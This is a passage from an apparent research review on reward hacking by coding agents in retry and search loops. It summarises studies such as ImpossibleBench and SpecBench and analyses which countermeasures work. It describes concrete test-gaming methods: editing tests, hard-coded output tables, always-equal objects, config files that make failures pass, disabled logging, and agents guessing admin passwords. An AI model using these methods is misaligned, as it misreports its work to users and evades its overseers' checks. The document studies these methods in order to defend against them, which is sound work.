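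Retrying up to n times can multiply the exploit rate by at most n, whether or not the attempts are independent. In a loop that feeds failures back, that limit applies to the average rate across the attempts, which can be higher than the rate on a first try. Suppose the agent can never do the task honestly, and its exploit rate doubles with each failure, from 1 per cent on the first try to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Five tries then produce an exploit 28 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent if the rate had stayed at 1. Someone who measured only clean first attempts would have expected at most 5 per cent.

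p_k can rise through the context effect, since each failure adds evidence to the conversation that honest work hasn't succeeded. It can also rise when the agent's behaviour on every task stays the same, because the tasks still open are the harder ones, as with fresh retries. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50 per cent chance of an honest pass on each try and no exploits, and the other half are impossible, with a 2 per cent chance of an exploit on each try. On the first try p_k is 1 per cent. By the fifth it is 1.9 per cent, since most of the easy tasks have already passed. The same sorting can lower p_k when exploits are easy to find on only a few tasks, because those tasks close early and exploits are hard to find on most of the rest, as in the Beta example of the previous section.

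*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) shows how quickly honest success rates can fall over repeated tries. The agents had to write an input that triggers a known security flaw, and they could submit any number of candidates within a run. Of the 340 runs that submitted anything, 48.5 per cent succeeded with the first candidate. Runs that failed on the first succeeded with the second 14.8 per cent of the time, and from the third onwards the success rate was about 3 per cent per try. If an agent with those success rates also exploited the scorer in a steady 1 per cent of tries, exploits would make up 2 per cent of passes on the first try, 6 per cent on the second and 25 per cent from the third onwards.

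It is less clear whether agents exploit more on hard tasks. In the puzzles of Roth and colleagues, most models exploited more as difficulty rose, for instance when the Tower of Hanoi had more disks. *ImpossibleBench*, which the next part describes, found the reverse. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The results probably differ because harder tasks made the exploit harder in only one of the studies. Reading a planted answer file takes the same effort however many disks the puzzle has, whereas gaming the tests of a large code repository still requires understanding the repository. Roth and colleagues also found that hack rates fell when the hack was harder to carry out. Sorting should therefore raise p_k most where the honest work is hard and the exploit is easy.

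### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on feedback and gaming. It alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and instructs agents to follow the specification. Any pass then counts as a cheat, so the pass rate directly measures how often agents exploit the tests.

Each task has two variants. In the one-off variant, one expected value is wrong. For example, the specification implies that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. The conflicting variant keeps the original check and adds a contradictory one, so the same input has to give both 2 and 3. Results on the conflicting variant are easier to interpret because an agent could read a one-off change as a correction to the specification, but no reading makes two contradictory checks consistent.

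The tasks came from SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest problems. After filtering, each variant had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 from the hard part of LiveCodeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the original fix and an empty change failed the altered tests, and dropped the alterations where either one passed (8.8 per cent of one-off and 3.4 per cent of conflicting alterations). They could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no reference solutions.

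The check shows that the reference fix fails, but not that every faithful fix would. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is doubtful for this reason. A test in the astronomy library astropy requires an error message to mention the missing attribute, and the added check requires the same message to mention the property. Both only search for a word in the message, so a message that named both would pass without any cheating. A few such cases would not change the overall finding, since the methods they found in the transcripts were mostly blatant.

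The paper tests eight models in two harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. The full scaffold gives the agent a command line, Python, a text editor and a tool for writing down its thoughts. The minimal scaffold has only a submission loop and no tools for LiveCodeBench, and a bare command loop for SWE-bench. The main results use the full scaffold for SWE-bench and the minimal one for LiveCodeBench. Agents could read and edit the tests, although the prompt forbade editing them. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback after each failure.

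GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of conflicting ones in the full scaffold. In the minimal scaffold, it cheated on three of 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9 per cent). OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of their models in the study, so the rates are of historical interest, but the comparisons between conditions are more likely to carry over to newer models.

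The methods differed between companies. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79 per cent of their cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods, including special-casing the tested inputs, as in the lookup table for the primes task. In one run, GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects compare as equal to any string, so that two contradictory checks both passed. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its own calls and returned a different value the second time.

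Zhong and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time.

| Change | Tasks | Scaffold | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submission → up to ten with feedback | Conflicting SWE-bench | Full by default; not stated beside the figures | Average of all tested | 33% | 38% |
| Loose → strict prompt | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Minimal | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
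| Loose → strict prompt | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Minimal | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Loose → strict prompt | Conflicting SWE-bench | Full | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Loose → strict prompt | Conflicting SWE-bench | Full | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

The strict prompt tells the agent to stop if it finds a flawed test, explain the flaw and not shape the code to pass it. The loose prompts tell it only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone, and the loosest adds that the code should pass all tests. On contest problems, the wording changed GPT-5's behaviour almost completely but had no statistically significant effect on its score on the original tasks. The effect on behaviour was much smaller on SWE-bench.

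On SWE-bench, models in the full scaffold solved more of the original tasks and also cheated on more of the impossible ones. The LiveCodeBench results were less clear, but most models cheated more in the full scaffold even when they solved fewer of the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers mostly train models in harnesses with tools, which would make cheating more likely in that setting. If so, part of the scaffold's apparent effect comes from a tendency to cheat that models learned from training in similar settings.

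### Why ten submissions added only five points

Feedback raised average cheating on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. Some of that three-point gain may also come from cheating. Zhong and colleagues ran model-based monitors over passing runs on the unaltered benchmarks, and most of the flagged transcripts they read showed real cheating.

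A five-point rise is small. If every submission on every task had an independent 33 per cent chance of a cheat, ten submissions would produce at least one cheat on 98 per cent of tasks. The outcome must depend heavily on the task, the model or what the agent has already decided. The two averages would fit agents cheating 87 per cent of the time on 38 per cent of tasks and never on the others. To match them with the Beta curve from the previous section, the correlation between two attempts at the same task would have to be about 0.92. Some of this correlation comes from averaging over eight models, because GPT-4.1 rarely cheated while others did so on half of the tasks. Shared context may add to it, since an agent that has already declared a test flawed can see its own statement when it tries again.

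The other explanation is that the comparison did not really remove the loop. In the full scaffold, the prompt includes the exact command the harness will use to run the tests, and the agent has a command line. Even an agent limited to one submission can therefore run the tests, read the failure, edit its code and run them again many times before submitting.

Current agents routinely run tests in a loop. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the study's parser could read their tool calls. The study found no case in which the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed, so running tests in a loop does not by itself lead to cheating on ordinary tasks.

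The five points measure what an outer loop adds to an agent that already has an inner one, so they are poor evidence about the effect of feedback itself. The tool-free LiveCodeBench scaffold would be a better test because its agents cannot run anything between submissions. Zhong and colleagues made that comparison on the one-off variant, but cheating there was so rare under the strict prompt that different outcomes on a few tasks would change the result.

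### What repeated failure does to the model

Researchers had noticed before *ImpossibleBench* that a loop can cause gaming without training. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt had a model repeatedly revise tweets to raise engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. They called this in-context reward hacking, although the toxicity was a side effect and the engagement score still measured what it was meant to measure.

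In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge while revising 23 college-application essays over five rounds. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed while those of human readers levelled off and then fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw only the finished essays, without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the loop rather than a general weakness of the judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds, but was not statistically significant when one had seen more than the other. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect. Both models are old, but current harnesses still sometimes put an author and a judge from the same model in one long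 conversation.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that feedback can cause more gaming than selection alone. In its main task, the only way to succeed was to edit a checklist file so that it falsely showed research tasks as complete. After a low score, the harness asked the model to reflect on how it could do better and let it try again in the same conversation. GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 independent attempts, but did so in 2 per cent of runs with reflection. The first result puts its single-attempt cheating rate below about 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so even ten independent attempts would have included cheating less than 0.3 per cent of the time. The stronger models of the time cheated in up to 97 per cent of runs.

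However, the setup was built to make this happen, since no honest attempt could score well and the prompt asked for a higher reward. The result shows that a context effect can be large, but it doesn't show how large the effect is on ordinary work.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also found that training can turn an effect of context into a disposition of the model. They trained GPT-4o-mini on its own successful attempts at a series of gameable tasks. When those attempts came from loops with reflection, the trained model edited its own reward function in two of three training runs, though rarely, whereas it never did so when they came from single attempts.

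More recently, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reported reward hacking rates on first and later tries for newer models. The researchers showed coding agents three programs by another agent, which had learned in training to cheat the test runner, usually with a configuration file that makes failing tests report as passing. The agent under study then wrote a solution to a different problem. If the solution failed, the harness returned the error output and let the agent revise in the same conversation.

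| Model | Hacks among first submissions | Hacks during feedback, on tasks that failed at first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 66.7% |

The right-hand column counts a task if any feedback round produced a hack, so it covers several tries and is not p_2. The feedback figures varied between repeats by about 9 points for GPT-5.5 and 13 for Claude Opus 5. Even so, testing only first submissions would suggest that GPT-5.5 almost never hacks. The drop for Claude Opus 4.7 may be a selection effect, because it had already passed about half of the tasks by hacking, and those tasks never reached the feedback stage.

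For the tricks this study counted, test failures substantially raised the hacking rate only when the model had already seen the trick or advice to use it. In another experiment, a planning agent wrote the plan and a second agent wrote the code, revising it after test failures. With a clean planner, twelve of the thirteen coding models produced no hacks in the loop, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked on 0.6 per cent of problems. With a planner that had learned to cheat, Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked on 4.7 per cent of problems in one attempt and 15.1 per cent in the loop. The count covers only three known tricks, so it would miss an agent that hard-coded the expected outputs.

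The repeated hacking that Roth and colleagues saw over ten games of Wordle fits this. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the agent knowing where the answer file is from the effect of it being more willing to use the file. Either effect would also occur in a Ralph loop if a run wrote the trick into its notes or left it in the code.

Agents can also come up with an exploit unaided when honest work looks hopeless. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, describes an agent that decided after about 25 steps that it could not complete its task honestly, then planned to insert 3,005 dummy tests and empty the existing ones. Another agent worked on a WebAssembly interpreter for some 1,500 steps before making it read the test suite's list of invalid files and reject exactly those.

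In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm". The "desperate" pattern may link failure to cheating. In one test, described by The Decoder, Claude had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. The pattern grew stronger as attempts failed, and Claude eventually used a shortcut that worked only for the test cases. Claude cheated more often when the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, and less often when they strengthened "calm". This is good evidence that the pattern affects cheating, but it doesn't show how much of the increase in cheating after ordinary failures is due to it. Telling a model that the stakes are high does not seem to have the same effect.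 When Roth and colleagues told models that their existence depended on winning, hack rates barely changed, and Claude and Gemini hacked somewhat less.

### Restricting the tests and letting the agent stop

Zhong and colleagues tested two restrictions using the full scaffold. Hiding the tests cut cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. With read-only tests, agents could still see what the code had to do, so honest performance recovered, and the harness undid any test edits before scoring. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but did nothing to stop special-casing or objects that compare equal to everything.

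A harness can also check for tampering before it accepts a pass. *SWE-Marathon* does this with tripwires that set the score to zero if the agent has interfered with the tests or the build tools. In 1,300 audited runs, agents submitted 132 bypasses, none of which earned any reward. In a retry loop, a check like this keeps known exploits from ending the loop with a pass, but it cannot stop exploits that its designers did not anticipate.

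After each attempt, Hu and colleagues' harness prompted the agent to say whether its code really solved the problem or bypassed the evaluator, then let the agent resubmit. Hack rates fell for every model, but most models still produced some hacks.

Among changes to the loop itself, letting the agent end the run produced the largest measured reduction in cheating. Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a fixed phrase that asked for human intervention and stopped the run. In the full scaffold on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, with a fairly small drop in honest performance. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The option suits retry loops because it ends the retries on tasks that only an exploit can pass, and these make up a growing share of the remaining tasks as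 a loop continues.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that this works but depends on the model. The study took ordinary repair tasks and broke the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. When only outside help could fix the fault, agents had enough evidence to know this after about seven or eight steps on average, but 34 per cent carried on until they had used all 80. Some guessed administrator passwords or disabled tests, and all these unsafe requests came after the agent had seen that it was stuck. Adding a tool to hand the task to a human cut the share that ran out of steps to 6.7 per cent, and the share that made unsafe requests after seeing the evidence from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified, so having a way to stop does not by itself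 explain the improvement.

The smaller Qwen3-Coder model used the new tool in only a fifth of the runs where it was needed. Chen and colleagues added a monitor to that model's harness that detects signs of a permanent fault and reminds the agent to review what it can still do. The share of stuck runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16 to 43 per cent, and performance on intact tasks hardly changed.

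Agents can also give up too early. In ten runs with the tool, the agent submitted an empty patch when the fault would have cleared after a retry or two. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70 to 64 per cent.

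## Search loops that keep the highest-scoring version

A retry loop stops when the tests pass. When the score is a number, such as the share of tests passed or the speed of a program, there is often no obvious stopping point, so the harness runs up to a fixed limit and delivers the highest-scoring version it found.

### Where each loop uses the score

In *linear refinement*, the agent edits the current code and runs the visible tests, and the harness passes the result to the next step. After a set number of steps, the harness returns the last version, regardless of its score. The Ralph loop works this way. The harness never uses the score to choose a version, so the score affects the final code only because the agent sees the test output and reacts to it.

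The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *Autoresearch* in March 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes it as also refining a single line of versions, but keeping an edit only if it improves the metric. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model and found 20 changes that sped up the training. Together, these changes sped up a larger model's training by 11 per cent. A loop like this also keeps some changes that do nothing. If none of the 700 had any effect and the measurements varied only at random, the loop would still have recorded about six new bests. The gain on the larger model is therefore better evidence of real improvement than the count of 20.

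AIDE, from the company Weco AI, organizes versions of the code in a tree rather than a single sequence. The root is the starting code, and every other node is a complete version. Three operations add nodes: *draft* tries a new approach, *debug* repairs a version that crashed, and *improve* refines one that works. In the basic design, the highest-scoring node becomes the parent for the next operation, so the score determines both what the agent works on next and what the harness returns at the end. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* plots one run in which nearly all of the first 60 versions descended from a single draft.

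Keeping the best version makes an exploit hard to get rid of. Suppose that each edit adds an exploit with probability a if the code has none, and removes it with probability d if it has one. After N steps of linear refinement, the chance that the final version contains an exploit is

[a / (a + d)] × [1 − (1 − a − d)^N]

With a = 1 per cent and d = 10 per cent, this is 6.3 per cent after ten steps and levels off at 9.1 per cent. If exploits outscore every honest version, a loop that keeps the highest-scoring version never drops one, and the chance follows the best-of-n formula, 1 − (1 − a)^N. That gives 9.6 per cent after ten steps and 63 per cent after a hundred. The agent is equally likely to write an exploit in both loops, so the difference comes from selection. The difference shrinks if the agent rarely removes exploits, and at d = 0 the two formulas are the same. Removal could easily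 be rare in practice, since an agent that sees every test pass has little reason to reopen the code.

### What SpecBench found

*SpecBench* ran all three loops on the same tasks. The reference solutions for its 30 tasks range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. Tasks have an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and the paper measures the gap between the two pass rates.

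Zhao and colleagues wrapped each search loop around a complete coding agent. They used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source tool, with several other models. They report 2,046 runs, though their breakdown by agent adds up to 1,912. Nearly every combination passed almost all the visible tests, so the differences between combinations are in their hidden-test results.

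| Agent | Effect of the search loop |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three loops |
| Codex | Highest hidden score with AIDE, largest gap with autoresearch |
| OpenCode | Largest gap with AIDE, higher hidden scores with autoresearch and linear refinement |

Tree search helped one agent, hurt another and made little difference to the third. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search loop mattered less than the model's capability. Weaker models, as measured by MMLU, an old test of general knowledge, had larger gaps. Each agent came with its own models, so comparing agents cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the coding harness.

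The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search and rose late under AIDE and linear refinement, while it stayed flatter under autoresearch. The gap among the worst tenth of runs often grew as the search went on.

Linear refinement never selects on the score, so selection cannot explain the rise there. A more likely cause is that the agent keeps adding fixes for single features without an overall design. If keeping the highest-scoring version preserves exploits, the curve for autoresearch should be steeper, but it is flatter. This may be because visible scores were close to the ceiling. If ten versions all pass 98 per cent of the visible tests, keeping the best of them is close to a random choice. Selection should matter most where visible scores differ widely, as in the C compiler task.

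### The compiler that AIDE threw away

The task had 46 visible test programs and 299 hidden tests. Partway through the AIDE run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. AIDE instead kept a lookup table that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex built the table by compiling the visible test programs with GCC, a standard C compiler already on the machine, and saving the programs' outputs. The new "compiler" computed a fingerprint of each source file it received, looked it up in the table and produced a program that printed the saved output.

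AIDE selected the table because it was 44 points ahead on the only score AIDE had access to. Autoresearch would have selected it too. Linear refinement would have returned the last version, which could have been the table, a repaired compiler or something worse. Selecting on the hidden tests would have kept the genuine compiler.

AIDE did not make Codex write the table, but repeatedly searching for a higher score gives an agent many chances to think of one. The loop certainly discarded a partly working compiler that the user could have developed further.

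### What the gap measures

Honest but incomplete work can also produce a gap, as it did in the SQL database with separate handlers. Zhao and colleagues argue that a genuine solution would have no gap, because the hidden tests check nothing beyond the specification. But a program can correctly implement only part of the specification, and the visible tests may happen to cover that part. When they classified the finished programs, they found that most of the gap came from missed edge cases and features that did not work together, not from deliberate exploits.

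*SpecBench*'s control case also shows that a program can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones without gaming. The control was a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different test suite. Nobody had optimised it against *SpecBench*'s visible tests, so it had no chance to game them, but it still scored 97.8 per cent on those and 83.3 per cent on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the roughly 50 hidden tests it failed involved invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs.

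A small gap can also be misleading, because a program that fails every test has no gap. On the compiler task, the gaps of AIDE runs ranged from 0 to 99 points with a median of 55, and the runs with no gap produced programs that did not work at all.

Larger tasks have more features that need to work together, and the gap at the 90th percentile rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Incomplete engineering would produce this pattern with or without a search loop. *SpecBench* is therefore good evidence that visible scores overstate quality in long projects, but weak evidence about how often search loops deliver exploits.

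### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

An earlier study from Weco AI, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), used a different test of whether gains were real. It gave agents 43 tasks from KernelBench, which involve speeding up a GPU kernel, a small program that does one operation on a graphics processor. The agents saw how fast the kernel was when run in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether it made full training runs faster. The study also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. There, the agents saw their scores on some test cases, and the researchers used the full set.

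A result counted as reward hacking if its visible score beat the baseline and its real score did not. Across three models, this happened in 73.8 per cent of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench. These averages include runs with a countermeasure. In runs without it, the rates were 78.5 and 44.1 per cent.

The hacking rate on KernelBench is high partly because hacking is defined broadly. The definition covers obvious exploits, such as a kernel that gains speed by disabling the gradients that training needs, but also legitimate speedups of operations that take little of the total time. If a kernel accounts for 1 per cent of a training step and the agent makes it twice as fast, training speeds up by only half a per cent. Timing noise could hide that gain, and the result would then count as a hack.

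The study also found that the problem grows with the length of the search, from 26.4 per cent at 10 steps to 57.8 per cent at 100. The abstract describes these figures as the rate of reward hacking, but the full text, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix to *SpecBench*, describes them as the share of tasks that improved on the visible score minus the share that improved in real use. This difference can understate the hacking rate but not overstate it, because tasks that improved only in real use reduce the difference.

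One would expect a rising rate from a loop that keeps the fastest kernel in the isolated test. As real gains run out, a growing share of the remaining improvements raises only the visible score. But every configuration used the same tree search, so the study cannot show how much of the rise came from selection and how much from the agent learning which edits raised the score.

The countermeasure was *retrospection*. At random steps or whenever the score improved, the harness showed the model the search history and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. Later prompts included a warning.

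| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking on KernelBench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15 per cent of steps helped but reviewing 10 or 20 per cent did not. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so some of the improvement may be chance. The ALE-Bench results are noisier still because they cover only ten problems. There is also little reason to expect much from retrospection, because it changed only the prompts. Even if the model recognised an exploit and warned against it, the exploit still had the highest score, and the loop could still build on it and return it.

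### Evolutionary search and leaky verifiers

Evolutionary systems keep a population of programs rather than one best version. A language model edits some of the higher-scoring programs, an evaluator scores the results, and those that score well become parents for the next round. An exploit that raises the score can then spread to many later programs.

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that wrote GPU kernels and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The system kept a log of optimised kernels and combined them in a final stage. After an outside user examined the kernels, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some were bogus. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana then acknowledged that its system had sometimes used a memory flaw in the scoring code to get around the correctness check. A kernel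 that gets around this check doesn't have to do the computation, so it can run faster than any correct kernel, and a search that ranks kernels by speed will put it at the top.

Mathematical searches have the same weakness. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, most of which ask for an object that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes came from approximating a condition that must hold everywhere. For example, if a function must be positive at every point but the program checks only a finite set of points, the search can find a function that dips below zero between them. Others came from an evaluator that relied on answers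 from cheap language models.

An invalid object can beat the true optimum of such a problem, so any violation that the evaluator misses may outrank every valid answer. Georgiev and colleagues don't give a rate for such exploits, but AlphaEvolve typically uses thousands of model samples per problem. An exploit that turns up once in a thousand samples would appear at least once in 3,000 about 95 per cent of the time. Mathematicians have an advantage over kernel engineers because they can often check the final object by a stricter method than would be practical at every step of the loop.

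### Selecting among harnesses and prompts

A search loop can edit the harness itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, lets them rewrite their own code and scores the results on benchmark tasks, all without changing the model's weights. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. One of the changes the search found was to add a selection loop inside the harness, which makes several attempts at a task and has another model pick the best.

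Most of the gain looks genuine. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9 per cent of tasks on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in several programming languages that was not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. In a side experiment on hallucination, however, one high-scoring version had removed the logging that the hallucination check relied on. This kind of hacking was more frequent when the researchers did not hide the checks from the agent.

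In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, by contrast, hacking fell as the search went on. An AIDE agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another AIDE agent. Each rewritten agent worked on a set of tasks using visible scores, and the loop kept the rewrite only if the agent's solutions did better on private data than those of any earlier agent. The loop accepted seven of 99 rewrites in an eight-day run. The researchers then gave the agents GPU kernels to speed up and, as in the earlier study, checked whether the gains held up in full training runs.

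| Agent | Cases of reward hacking, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% (about 21) |
| After 47 steps | 39% (about 15) |
| After 85 steps, the final agent | 32% (about 12) |
| Weco AI's agent, built by its engineers | 39% (about 15) |

With 38 cases, a fall from 21 to 12 is close to what chance could produce, and the researchers measured it along a single lineage. If the fall is real, the private grade is the most likely reason. In the earlier kernel study, the winner was selected by the same score the agent was trying to raise. Here, an agent whose solutions were good only on the visible score got a poor private grade and its code was not carried forward, so the grade penalised one consequence of hacking without measuring hacking directly.

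The researchers could not say which changes to the agent lowered the rate. The final agent tells the model in every code-writing prompt that a private test will score the work. It also divides its effort among five drafting strategies instead of always extending the best version. A new penalty for scores far from those of the other top versions cannot be the cause, because replaying it on finished runs never changed which version the agent returned.

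The final agent also contains a patch for a scoring script that had failed on every test case if any single case failed. The researchers point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it probably also raised the agent's grade. Because the loop accepts rewrites by their grade, it could also have accepted a harmful change to the scorer that raised the grade.

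Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports prompt-search loops in which one model rewrites another's instructions and the harness keeps a rewrite if the measured score does not fall. In a document-review system, a judge model compared the agent's explanations with reference explanations and gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation included those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

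In an early prototype of another loop, the optimiser replaced a code-quality judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the harness silently filled in 3 out of 5 for each missing one. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the harness promoted the broken prompt. A careless edit and a rule that kept whatever scored best were enough to cause this, without a model that tends to cheat.

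These are one engineer's accounts of his own systems, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. They also show how selection can raise the per-attempt exploit rate, p. A best-of-n loop doesn't change p and affects one result at a time, but a winning prompt is used in every later task. Single attempts by the finished system would then nearly all contain the terms the judge scores highly. This would look like a disposition of the model, even though selection had put the behaviour in the prompt.

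### Scoring with tests the agent cannot see

The direct remedy is to give the agent one set of tests and choose the winner with another. A table of saved outputs cannot contain answers to tests the agent never saw. In the compiler run, the genuine compiler would have won by 43 points under this rule.

However, once the harness uses hidden tests to choose a version, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of quality, because the winner is partly the version that happened to do well on them. Suppose a loop compares 100 versions that each have an independent 70 per cent chance of passing any given test. On 19 hidden tests, the best version will pass about 93 per cent on average. The largest hidden set in Wahi's systems had 19 tests, and most of the others had four to eight. A reliable final score requires a further set of tests that neither the agent nor the selection step has used. *Recursive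 self-improvement of AI research agents* followed this practice by testing its agents on four outside benchmarks.

Wahi also plants a *canary*, a test that no honest attempt can pass because its reference answer is wrong. The idea came from an accident in which agents that could read saved answer files passed all 47 cases in one suite, including one with a nonsensical answer. The same system without file access passed 68.1 per cent. Canaries suit loops that keep the highest-scoring version, because the loop will keep a version that passes everything, and the harness can then check it. But a canary only catches exploits that copy the reference answers. It would probably have missed the compiler table, because Codex filled the table with real GCC output, which would not have matched a deliberately wrong answer.

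### Wider tests

Another option is to show the agent more tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, first simple ones and then ones about as hard as the hidden tests, with mixed results. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

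They suggest that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the signal, and backfire when the combinations are too hard for it. They attribute the compiler result to conflicting demands placed on tightly connected code. An agent that saves outputs in a table avoids this problem, because each new visible test only adds an entry. More tests make it easier to guide an agent's honest work, but they don't stop an agent that has given up on doing that work.

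### Repairing the verifier

The remaining option is to fix the flaws before a search finds them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common such flaws are. They told three frontier models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent, without seeing the code of the verifier (the program that checks the result). This figure measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often an agent would exploit them unprompted. It matters for search loops because they attempt the same task many times.

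The repair process is also a loop, with three roles. A *hacker* agent tries to pass without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the verifier to block whatever worked, and a *solver* checks that honest work still passes. The solver is necessary because a fixer can always block exploits by rejecting more submissions. In one case, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save money, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference did not use.

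| Benchmark | Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Following publicly reported exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench | Following publicly reported exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 39% | 17% |

The hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than the attackers in the table. To compensate, the researchers let the hacker read the verifier's code and applied fixes from one task to others. This sharing helps explain why KernelBench did so much better, because all its tasks use the same verifier and one repair protects them all. Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, which can have their own flaws.

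A partial repair helps less in a long search than in a single attempt. If it cuts the chance of an exploit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 attempts falls from 63 to 9.5 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 63 per cent even after the repair.

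## Choosing attempts or single steps with a model as judge

Many harnesses use a language model as the scorer, especially where nobody has written tests. Selection then favours exploits if the judge tends to score them higher than honest work, and removes them if it tends to reject them.

### Ranking finished attempts

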